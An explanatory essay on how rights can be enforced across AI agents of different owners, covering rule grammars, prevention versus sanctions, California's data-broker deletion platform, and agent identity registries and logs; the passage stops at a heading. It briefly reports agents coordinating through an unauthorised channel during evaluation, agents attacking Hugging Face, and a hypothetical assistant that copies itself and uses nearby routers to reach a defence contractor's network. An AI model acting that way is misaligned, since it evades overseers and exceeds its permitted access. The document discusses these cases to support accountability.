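# Enforcing Rights Collectively Across AI Agents and Human Institutions

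## What it means to enforce a right collectively

An AI agent is a software system, usually containing a large language model, that acts towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals have begun to interact, and when their interactions wrong someone, there may be no single company or authority able to remedy it. Collective enforcement is the attempt to uphold a rule in such cases through several agents and institutions (platforms, regulators, courts, other people's agents), none of which controls the others.

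Most research on this idea tests whether groups of agents follow rules such as "do not collude", and much less concerns a right that a particular person can claim. This difference affects how to interpret almost every result in the field.

### How agents of different owners meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop. The language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the tools available, and the model receives the outcome and plans the next step. On this definition, a system that reads a CV, looks up a certificate, requests a missing document and then files a recommendation is an agent, but a program that reads the CV, outputs one number and stops is not. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each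 other does or knows, even if only through a file they both edit.

Some of these meetings happen by design. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation through a third agent. One user cares about the beach and the other about public transport. Each assistant can bid, and one may give way in return for a payment, which it later spends on something that matters more to its user. Common technical standards, such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents from different makers to work together. The paper points out that there may be nobody who can see the state of the whole system, and it cites preliminary studies in which the more capable assistant got its user the better deal.

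Other meetings between agents are accidental, as when a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead. The company may still believe it controls every agent involved.

Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Most ran internal assistants or tightly limited agents for customers. Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The infrastructure for agents to transact is arriving, though. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

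### A right has a holder

The word "right" has several meanings in law, and here it means a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry says that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. If an employee has a claim to wages, the employer has a duty to pay that employee, and giving the same sum to charity does not fulfill it. This analysis comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). A claim need not rest on a contract; a child's right against abuse, for example, binds every other person.

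A legal right normally comes with a remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* entry, courts will typically hear a complaint about a legal right and grant an order, restitution or compensation, and typically only the person who held the right can bring the action. Some legal rights are unenforceable, such as a claim that has lapsed with time, but they are exceptions.

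For example, a job applicant might apply to an employer through a recruitment platform, whose agent reads her application and ranks it against the others. A second agent, belonging to a vendor that sells candidate assessment to many employers, scores her answers to a set of questions. The employer's own agent combines the rank and the score and sends her a rejection, without a person having looked at any of it. If the law gives her the right to have a human review the decision, she is the holder of that right and the employer is the obvious duty-bearer, although a meaningful review also requires records held by the platform and the vendor. The remedy is a genuine review, and a reopened application if the rejection turns out to be wrong.

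The applicant has no agent of her own and may not know that the vendor exists, so an analysis based only on norms can easily overlook her. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) adopts a dictionary definition of a norm as "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", and the applicant is not a member of the group that judged her. A norm can also be enforced without giving any particular person a claim to its benefit. Suppose that three pricing agents collude, an enforcer catches them, and prices fall back. The norm against collusion is in force again, but the customers who overpaid have received no refund. Enforcing a right is not complete until its holder receives what the duty-bearer owes. An experiment that shows fewer violations is therefore evidence about norms, but it does not establish whether anyone in the applicant's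 position would be better off.

Under present law, the agents themselves can't owe her the duty. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of culpability in AI systems, classes AI as property, which lacks the legal personhood needed to hold rights or bear duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for agents, attaches every obligation to a legal person for the same reason. Its registry excludes any agent whose ownership is ambiguous, and an agent detached from its principal loses its authority when its credential expires. There is also a practical obstacle, since dismissal and liability deter people but have little effect on an agent whose identity may last only as long as its task.

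A right can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, give the example of a person who has a legal right to move freely in a building but whose way out is always blocked by barriers. They model such cases by recording the actions each party can perform separately from the duties and legal powers each party holds. A duty is "ungrounded" when its bearer has no remaining way to perform it, as when a broker in their worked example still has a duty to sell an owner's goods after a creditor has seized them. The applicant could easily face the same problem if the employer accepts that it must review her case but appoints a reviewer who cannot open the vendor's file.

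### The work of enforcement

Any enforcement system, with or without AI in it, has roughly six jobs:

- stating the rule, in a form that everyone who applies it will read the same way
- tracing an act to a person or organisation that must answer for it
- detecting violations
- deciding disputed cases
- sanctioning violators, which means imposing a cost such as a warning, a fine, a loss of reputation or exclusion
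- repairing the harm to the holder

Research on AI agents leans towards sanctions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also concentrates on them because it treats them as the point where rules acquire consequences. But it separates the sanction from the functions that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and it lists failures of repair among the things to test. Repair here seems to mean restoring cooperation within a group of agents, whereas an applicant outside the group needs her review.

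Making a violation technically impossible removes some of this work. The research literature calls this regimentation, or in plainer terms, it is prevention by design. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats it as one of two ways to enforce a norm, the other being sanctions that work like fines, and notes that it takes autonomy away from agents. In the applicant's case, the employer's software could refuse to send any rejection until a person has signed it. That would be cheap and would catch plain omissions. But the software could not tell a reviewer who read the file from one who only clicked "approve", so if a right requires more than a formality, someone still has to check afterwards.

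Someone also has to pay for enforcement. Even a right to be left alone requires police and courts, a point for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites legal scholars Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein. When several parties share the job, each is better off if another pays, a problem known as enforcement free-riding.

### Three arrangements

Who can do these jobs depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three arrangements by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

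| | One organisation | Common framework | Open setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their name for it | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
| Who sets the rules | The organisation that deploys every agent | The participants by agreement, or a mediator such as a marketplace | No central authority; some participants adopt shared standards voluntarily |
| What trust rests on | Knowing where each agent came from | The framework | Verification, or there is none |
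| Who can act on a failure | The organisation | Each organisation for its own agents, the framework for what passes between them | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only collective action |
| Example | An IT help-desk agent inside a firm | Retailers' pricing agents on one marketplace | A personal agent that deals with whatever website it finds |

Their analogy for the middle column is international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

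The applicant's case also belongs in the middle column, but only just. Where a vendor merely runs an agent for an organisation, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying a single agent. The chain would then have two governors, but this vendor scores candidates for many employers by its own methods, so it is better to count three. If the applicant had applied through a personal agent that no one could rely on to keep any terms, part of the case would move to the right-hand column.

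Reid and colleagues wrote the framework for organisations that want to deploy agents safely, and they leave aside failures in which a human principal does not abide by the agreed governance. This limit matters a good deal for rights, because an employer that knows it owes a review and doesn't provide one is such a principal. The three arrangements are still a good guide to who can reach which agent, but they were not meant to show who will make a reluctant duty-bearer perform.

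### One controller or many

Enthusiasts for decentralised systems tend to underestimate the case for a single controller, one system or authority that makes, applies and enforces all the rules.

A single controller would apply one reading of each rule, whereas organisations that share a message format can still disagree about what its fields mean. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples, and "human review" is at least as open to interpretation. A single controller would also be fast, because it would have authority over both sides and could undo an agent's action directly. Without one, an owner whose agent has committed it to another organisation can't reverse the action alone and must rely on cooperation, contracts or courts, all of which move at human speed. A single controller also wouldn't have to wait for others to join in, so free-riding would not arise.

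Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) made a practical case against relying on a central authority in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. They argued that it was unreasonable to expect one person to control all the robots, and that nobody would want to reprogram everything whenever a robot joined or left. They were also sceptical of letting everyone program freely and sending conflicts to a central arbiter, because the arbiter could receive more requests than it could handle.

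Giving one authority all six jobs also concentrates power. A mistake or a break-in there can defeat everybody's rights at once, and no one else has the standing to correct it. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that authority to settle disputes can become biased, unaccountable or open to capture, in which an enforcer's decisions come to favour those it is meant to police. If the recruitment platform were the controller in the applicant's case, it could order a review within minutes, but it would be ruling on a rejection that its own ranking helped to produce.

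A single controller probably works best for rules that matter only inside one firm, but it can fail people outside the firm. An employer that ran every agent in the chain could give the applicant her review tomorrow, but it could just as easily decide that she wasn't due one. She therefore still needs a regulator or a court outside the system. Having several enforcers helps her only if they are independent and will act. If each assumes another is handling her complaint, she is no better off than with one enforcer that ignores it.

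### From traffic laws for robots to institutions for agents

Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle way called social laws, which are constraints adopted in advance that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without an arbiter or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked this out for robots on a square grid. Under their first law, every robot follows one fixed, snaking route through all the points. This guarantees that no robots collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a full circuit passes 10,000 points, and a robot may have to complete most of it to reach a neighbouring point. A second law lets robots sense their immediate neighbours and give way at junctions, which leaves them free to plan near-optimal paths. They also proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete, meaning that no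 known method is fast in every case. The scheme assumes that programmers comply and includes no way to detect or penalise violations. Its laws are norms that give a robot's owner no claim to compensation for a crash.

Electronic institutions, which followed in the late 1990s and 2000s, moved the rules into the software through which agents interacted. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, says they "define the rules of the game in agent societies" by fixing what agents may do and when. According to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), agents could not violate norms at all in ISLANDER, an early tool for designing these institutions. Such prevention by design suits an auction house that can reject an invalid bid, but it does less for duties that somebody must perform outside the software.

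By 2006 Boella and colleagues were defining the field around agents that can decide whether to follow a norm. This makes norms soft constraints, so the system has to monitor behaviour and apply sanctions. In the journal issue they introduced, Davidsson and Johansson concluded that the more open an artificial society is, the more it must rely on the agents' owners and designers for good behaviour. This literature does discuss rights, and Hohfeld's analysis was among its sources, but in the definition that Boella and colleagues quote from Jones and Carmo, the rights belong to the agents inside the system. In *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, Boer and Sileno (2018) described the absence of a central controller with dictatorial powers as a key property of multi-agent design, but could think of no practically valuable system that used the approach to combine interesting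 sets of intelligent behaviours.

Language models changed that by supplying general-purpose agents that thousands of unconnected owners could deploy. Research from 2025 and 2026 returns to the old questions with agents whose conduct nobody can fully specify in advance. Törnberg opens with a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI coordinated through an unauthorised channel. He draws seven design principles from the study of human institutions, including that authority be accountable and open to challenge. He treats them as hypotheses because human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, while an operator can copy or replace an agent at will. His example is scientific publishing, where the rules mostly protect a shared record. But he concludes that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, backed by records of what their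 agents did. The applicant's claim to a review depends on having both an identifiable party and those records.

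## Writing a right as a rule that many systems can apply

In ordinary language, the job applicant's right is to have a person reconsider her rejection. The employer, the platform, the vendor and a regulator could all accept that wording and still act differently, because it leaves open who must arrange the review, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. Independent systems can apply a right consistently only if someone settles these details in the same way for all of them.

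### A grammar for rules

In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar of institutions, which breaks any rule, from a statute to a village custom, into five parts. Saba Siddiki and colleagues added a sixth in 2011, the object, because the original version ran an action together with the thing it acts on. The applicant's right looks like this in the six-part version, with an invented deadline and penalty:

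| Part | What it states | The applicant's right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | Who the rule binds | An employer whose software has rejected an applicant |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | The action | review |
| Object | What the action affects | the application |
| Condition | When, where and how | within 30 days of her request, through a person who can read the whole file and change the result, |
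| Or else | The consequence of a violation | or else the regulator fines the employer and orders it to reopen the application. |

The parts also separate weaker statements from stronger ones. "Employers reply within a month" has no "must" and no "or else", and Crawford and Ostrom call it a shared strategy. With a "must" it becomes what they call a norm, and only with an "or else" does it become a rule. (Research on AI agents mostly says "norm" for both.)

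Their standard for an "or else" is demanding. People have to have agreed on the penalty through some collective procedure, and further rules or norms have to make it somebody's business to watch for violations and somebody's to impose the penalty. One line about the employer therefore needs other lines about other parties. For the applicant they would probably include these:

- The employer must tell her that software made the decision and that she can ask for a review.
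- The platform and the vendor must give the reviewer their records on her within ten days.
- The applicant may complain to the regulator if no review arrives.
- The regulator must investigate her complaint and answer it.

The employer may be unable to perform its duty without the line about records. The line about complaints gives her something to claim, since the rule would otherwise be only a norm about employers.

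This grammar can easily obscure the applicant, who appears in the table only as someone whose request starts the time limit. A later revision by Christopher Frantz and Siddiki separates direct from indirect objects, so "must give a review to the applicant" has a separate field for the person who receives the review. Anyone who encodes rights for software should use that field, because a file that records only the action and the penalty is enough to police employers but doesn't show who can demand performance.

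Several proposals would have agents read rules in this form. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check an agent's constraints against machine-readable rules before the agent is deployed. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the rules in a governance graph, which defines who can act, what others can observe and which actions are penalized. Neither format settles what terms such as "human review" mean, so an adjudicator will sometimes have to decide.

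### Blocking a violation or responding to it

A written rule still leaves a choice between prevention by design and enforcement after the fact.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes a good case for preventing violations. A sanction works only on an agent that values something the institution controls, such as its standing in a marketplace, whereas a check placed between an agent's decision and the machinery works on any agent. In Ghoroghi's proposed system, agents for tenants, owners and operators send commands to a building's heating system. A verifier compares each command with the rules and with a model of the building, and blocks any command that breaks the rules. Preventing the harm also spares the right's holder from having to seek repair afterward.

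Enforcement copes better than a hard block with vague terms and with conduct outside the software. It also leaves room for a justified breach, whereas an agent can't override a hard block in an emergency. A hard block may also be wrong. Ghoroghi's verifier, for example, relies on a model with calibration errors and drifting sensors, so somebody has to audit it and hear complaints about commands it wrongly blocked.

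Prevention is also limited because a rule for a building usually concerns a state, such as a flat staying above a certain temperature, while the software blocks commands. A cold spell that the model did not predict can take the flat below the limit even if every command passed the check. Refusing a command can do the same if it leaves the heating with no instruction. Ghoroghi therefore requires that a refused command leave the building under a fallback that someone has certified as safe, and that monitoring continue after a permitted one. When agents share a building's spare heat or electrical capacity, each permitted command uses some of it, which gives them a reason to submit their requests before other agents do.

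The applicant could be harmed in the same way. Suppose the employer's software does block every unsigned rejection. The employer's agent then sends her nothing, her application stays open, and the employer gives the job to someone else. She has lost the job without a review, even though every command complied with the rule. A fallback might treat four weeks of silence as a rejection she can contest, and monitoring would mean counting the applications that never received a decision.

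### Learning rules from the way a community enforces them

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, doubts that anyone can write complete enough rules in advance. An agent's instructions, like an employment contract, can't cover every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts by looking to norms and laws, which are incomplete too. Hadfield therefore wants agents to have normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which conduct provoked them and adjust. A sanction might be a fine, a complaint, a withdrawn certificate or a customer who stops buying.

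The idea builds on a model that Hadfield published with the political scientist Barry Weingast in 2012. In the model, order depends on ordinary members of a group punishing misconduct, even when they were not its victims and lose something by punishing it. They have to punish the same things, so they need a classification institution to give them a common answer to what counts as misconduct. In a small band of foragers this institution may be no more than talk around the fire, while a modern state has legislatures and courts.

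Hadfield and her co-authors suggest several such institutions for AI agents. Certificate authorities, which now vouch for the identity of websites, could also vouch for an agent's conduct, and reputation networks could record how it has behaved. They also propose new bodies in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would set standards, publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and answer agents' questions while the agents work. The employer's agent could ask whether a two-minute check by a trainee counts as a human review, and get an answer based on cases a jury had decided. The grammar has no comparable way to settle what the vague words in its fields mean.

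So far this is a theory and a research agenda about norms. One weakness when the rule is a right is that an agent that predicts sanctions well can also predict when none will come. Hadfield and her co-authors recognise this and define compliance separately, by counting the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those expected of a law-abiding one, whether or not anyone punishes them. This measure is sensible, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to comply.

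Unreported violations are a bigger problem. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't complain, and an agent that learns from complaints will learn that skipping the review is normal. The people who most need a right are often poorly placed to penalize anyone for violating it. And if an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it, it will inevitably violate some people's rights as it learns.

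### Fuller's requirements

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* lists eight requirements that a system must meet to count as legal, which offer a way to compare the two approaches. Its rules must be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials must apply them as announced. Fuller also thought of legality as joint work between those who write rules and those who interpret them. He wrote that "no single concentration of intelligence, insight, and good will" could ensure its success, in a passage that Chaffer and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. Hadfield and Weingast reached a similar list by reasoning that many independent punishers can't coordinate on rules that are obscure or keep changing.

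A written rule passes the test of being *public* if its author publishes it. If agents have to infer a rule from sanctions, only those who can see the sanctions can learn it. A large platform with years of complaint records would know the rule far better than a newcomer, unless a classification institution publishes its rulings.

The written rule is *clear* when it specifies dates and sums, but unclear when it uses phrases like "human review". A classification institution can be clearer about particular cases if it gives every agent the same answer.

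A statute is stable because it changes on a known date. A rule that an agent learns from enforcement can shift whenever enforcement does, so a cut in the regulator's budget would look to the agent like a change in the law. This is partly useful, because the agent notices when officials have stopped applying a rule as announced. But a person whose right is neglected is better off with an agent that still follows the text than with one that has noticed the neglect.

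Both written and learned rules can be impossible to obey. A written rule is impossible to obey if it requires a review from an employer that cannot get the vendor's file, and a learned rule is if the first warning an agent gets is a penalty.

A written rule, with a classification institution to answer questions about its vague terms, seems a better foundation for rights than learning from sanctions alone. What systems learned from sanctions would depend too much on the people who already know how to complain.

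### One request to every data broker

California has written a right in a form that hundreds of independent organisations apply. The evidence concerns rights that particular people hold, but the companies that must respect them run ordinary software, not AI agents.

California's Delete Act of 2023 fits the grammar closely. It binds data brokers, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) defines in *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform ("DROP") Update and Presentation* (2025) as businesses that knowingly collect and sell the personal information of consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a broker must open the state's deletion platform at least once every 45 days from 1 August 2026, and must delete a person's information within 45 days of receiving their request. The "or else" is a penalty of $200 per request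 per day, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that brokers get no grace period to correct a failure.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes how the platform, known as DROP, handles deletion requests. A resident enters details such as an email address and phone number once, and DROP immediately hashes them, which turns them into scrambled codes. Each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches. If it finds one, it must delete the data it holds on that person, and delete it again if it later re-collects it. The broker then reports a standard result: deleted, exempt, opted out or not found. Requests still waiting show as pending.

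"Opted out" is the kind of fallback Ghoroghi recommends. If the details match several people, the broker may keep the records but can no longer sell or share them, so even an uncertain match gives the requester some protection.

The system's early numbers are impressive. More than 550,000 Californians had signed up by the beginning of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), and a request reaches over 650 registered brokers. For 99% of consumers, at least one broker had deleted data, and for 70%, at least 100 had. The 70% figure is more informative because a single deletion is a low bar. Both figures depend on brokers' own reports, and a report of "not found" can mean either that the broker has no data or that its matching failed.

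Contacting each broker separately was worse. TechInformed describes a 2026 study from the ACM FAccT conference in which researchers audited the request processes of 250 brokers and found that 43% made it impossible for consumers to exercise all the rights the law requires. A person contacting brokers one by one would have met those obstacles repeatedly.

A broker that unlawfully ignored all of the roughly 450,000 requests DROP held in early August would have owed $90 million a day. Actual cases have been much smaller and have concentrated on getting brokers into the registry. CalPrivacy has brought 17 actions against data brokers in a sweep aimed at unregistered ones. One of those brokers, SalesIntel, agreed to pay $36,400 over late registration and to honour DROP requests, as Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports. Registered brokers also pay $200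 for each day that wrong information about them stays in the registry, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that honest mistakes count. The focus on registration makes sense because a request can't reach a broker that is missing from the registry.

It will take longer to learn whether brokers really delete data. Draft rules summarised by Wilson Sonsini would require each broker to hire an independent auditor, who would examine system logs and deletion commands and could not rely mainly on management's word. The first reports would be due on 1 November 2028 and cover the period from August 2026.

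### A signal from the browser

California's other machine-readable right is the right to stop a business from selling or sharing personal information. A browser can state this choice through an opt-out preference signal, such as Global Privacy Control, which it sends to each website the user visits. From 1 January 2027, Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.136* bars businesses from offering a browser without a setting that sends this signal, and requires the setting to be easy to find. Foley & Lardner explain that a browser maker that complies is not liable when a website ignores the signal. The browser maker and the website therefore have separate duties, much as the applicant's right needed separate lines for the employer and the vendor.

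Sending an opt-out signal has not guaranteed that companies honor it. In November 2026 the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million to resolve claims that included a failure to process opt-out signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must also test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices. The vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, reports that Polaris ignored browser signals and that its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel, a piece of code that passes information about a visit to Meta. The regulator observed the button doing this, but deletion inside a broker's database is harder to check because outsiders cannot see it.

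Under a different kind of order, the retailer Filson must, within 30 days, stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies. Its fine was only $217,987, partly because it showed that it couldn't pay a multi-million-dollar one. The ban doesn't depend on Filson's finances, which gives regulators a practical reason to use prevention when a company can't pay a larger fine.

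Several enforcers share this work. California's Attorney General announced in *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) that it had obtained $1.8 million from Lyft over an app with no way to opt out. The joint investigation of Polaris also led to Minnesota's first action under its own privacy law. CalPrivacy is now preparing rules that would name Global Privacy Control and make clear that a website must honour it before any tracker runs. Wilson Sonsini expect the rules to ease recognition of the signal in the 13 other states with similar requirements. Fines and orders change what companies do next, but they don't retrieve data already sold.

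### Which rights fit

The rights to deletion and to opt out are easy for machines to apply. The holder doesn't have to justify her request, and nobody has to weigh her interest against the company's in each case. The company either does what is required by a set date or it doesn't. For deletion, a registry also lists everyone who owes the duty, and hashing lets a broker recognise the holder without the state sending it her details. Legislators and regulators had already done the difficult work of deciding what the terms cover.

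California's general right to delete, which applies to businesses beyond data brokers, has so far covered only information that a business collected from the consumer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a new law extends the right to information obtained from third parties, starting in January 2027. In the grammar, this changes only the object, but until the law takes effect a company can comply fully and keep much of what it knows about someone. The data broker rules have gaps too. They exclude companies covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform*. That federal law governs background checks, so the applicant probably couldn't use DROP against a firm whose report had led an employer to reject her.

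Even within DROP, a broker decides for itself whether the law lets it keep a record. If it reports the record as "exempt", the status code doesn't show whether that legal conclusion is correct. Applying other rights mostly requires such conclusions. For example, whether an employer discriminated depends on its reasons and how it treated comparable people, and whether a hearing was fair depends on what happened in it.

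The applicant's right falls between these cases. A shared platform could send one request to the employer, the recruitment platform and the vendor, which would help her even if she had never heard of the vendor. It could start timing their responses, confirm that the records had arrived and report that a reviewer had upheld the rejection. But it couldn't show that the reviewer had done more than click a button.

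## Tracing an agent's act to someone who must answer for it

The applicant knows which employer rejected her, so she has someone to complain to, but she may never learn which vendor's agent scored her answers. Someone harmed by an unknown agent on the open internet may have no name to start from. Penalising the agent is a poor substitute for finding its principal, because agents are easy to replace.

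### How an agent escapes a penalty

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI service and works with a group of cheap open-source agents that examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

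Deleting an agent leaves nothing to penalise, and copying it leaves too many possible culprits. Renaming an agent lets its owner escape a penalty. If a marketplace bans an agent for cheating, the owner loses whatever the agent would have earned there, but can avoid that loss by registering a new agent. The real penalty is therefore the smaller of the lost earnings and the price of a new identity. When a new identity is nearly free, a ban does little to deter cheating, however lucrative the marketplace. Reputation scores have the same weakness. An owner can also run many identities at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

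Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI agent to a human principal. Thick identity would sort AI systems into stable units with goals of their own, so that the law could penalise an agent directly. Thin identity is the better place to start for enforcing rights, since the principal has the money to pay compensation and the staff to carry out a review.

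Investigators can sometimes trace an agent without any special system. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) recount that in July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. They expect tracing to be harder when a malicious owner covers its tracks, or when an agent has no human principal and runs on poorly monitored machines.

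### Number plates for agents

The basic proposal resembles a car's number plate. Chan and colleagues split it into an agent ID, which identifies one running instance of an agent, and identity binding, in which someone verifies the legal identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. The ID has to be specific to the instance because many users can run the same model for different purposes. Existing identifiers are poor substitutes. Several users may share an internet address, and a login token for one website can't connect an agent's actions there to its actions elsewhere or to those of sub-agents it created.

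*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, responds to the concern that very general AI capabilities could emerge from a network of specialised agents before any single system has them. Among other safeguards, it proposes that agents be bound to their owners before they can enter any market for agents. A central directory would give each agent an unforgeable identifier and attach it to the owner's verified legal identity. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents, because a registered agent could otherwise use unregistered ones to commit violations on its behalf.

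The same team's earlier *Virtual Agent Economies* relied more on decentralised identifiers, which an owner controls without any central authority. For disposable agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggested a very light version that anyone can derive from a cryptographic key without registering anywhere. Anyone can then create a new identity at will, which brings back the renaming problem. Even a permanent identifier does little for enforcement unless it can be traced to a legal person. The paper also mentions the much tougher option of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal.

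Linking agents to people reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that it could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and help attackers find valuable targets, and they accept that some uses of agents should not require it. They also point out that the link needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could keep the record and release it for legal action, much as internet providers share information about their customers in criminal investigations.

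Hadfield and colleagues report a more detailed version from a workshop in August 2026. An owner would register an agent with a third-party registry and receive a pseudonym for it, which other parties could check without learning the owner's name. Those parties might ignore the pseudonym for a small purchase but ask for proof of authority or the owner's identity before a large transfer. A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive data and disclose it only through due process of law after a harm. Participants thought that industry could begin this without new legislation or a new public body.

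China has gone further and built a national system. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the bodies that run it, explain how it divides the information. The Ministry of Public Security knows who each owner is but not which agents they run. The State Information Center can link each agent to a pseudonym but not to the person behind it. Platforms and other businesses have access to neither record, and a legal authority that wants an owner's name has to compel both agencies. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing mathematical stops a state from identifying an owner for a bad reason, and that the split only ensures both agencies will have a record of it.

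They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. Separately, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported that in June China's market regulator published national standards for connecting agents, including one for identity codes. The standards are guidance. By late July, more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received codes, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026).

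Many organisations can't reliably tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are essentially passwords for software. If several agents use one key, even their owner may be unable to say which of them acted. The US standards agency NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity, but it gives no guidance on implementation.

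A registry's reliability also depends on how well its entries are checked. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Even an accurate registry can lead to the wrong person, since a fraudster could pay somebody else to register as the owner. Such a "straw principal", as He and colleagues acknowledge, is a real legal person but not the responsible one. Whoever controls a registry that agents need in order to trade also has considerable power over the agents' owners.

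These systems mostly serve businesses that deal with an agent directly, and authorities that investigate one. The applicant did neither, and she would learn nothing new from a pseudonym for the employer's agent. She needs to find out who else was involved and what they did.

### Recording who did what for whom

He and colleagues describe tracing as two links that a court has to establish, one from the act to the agent and one from the agent to the principal. In the Chinese system, an agent supports the first link by attaching a signed proof of its identity to each request. A service doesn't have to require this proof, and a request without it leaves no such evidence. Signing every message would give stronger evidence, but it would also make it easier to follow everything an agent does within a service.

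Tomašev and colleagues, in their paper on distributed AGI, want logs that nobody can alter without detection. Each entry would contain a hash of the entry before it. If someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one in the next entry, so anyone with a copy of a later hash could detect the change. The logs would record an agent's instructions, tool use and the state of its environment as well as its output, so that investigators could reconstruct how a harm happened.

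Such a log can show that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true or that nobody left one out. If both sides recorded each exchange, the vendor would have to explain any difference between what it says it received and what the platform says it sent. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a legal duty to record every handoff between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Most handoffs are not logged. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do, but Srinivasan argues that a law is still needed to make companies use them.

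These logs would reduce the applicant's privacy more than anyone else's. They would contain her CV, answers and scores, and nobody could delete these from a log that can't be altered. A partial solution is to put only hashes of the records in the permanent log and keep the records separately, where each company can delete them. But once a company deletes a record, the remaining hash proves very little.

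Records of delegation establish on whose authority each agent acted. The employer might authorise its agent to assess the applicant, and that agent might authorise the vendor's agent only to score her answers. Each grant should be narrower than the one before, so that no agent gains powers the principal never gave. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one such step well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. Even a complete chain would establish only technical permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can't determine whether someone validly granted legal authority or who bears responsibility for the agent.

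### Money set aside in advance

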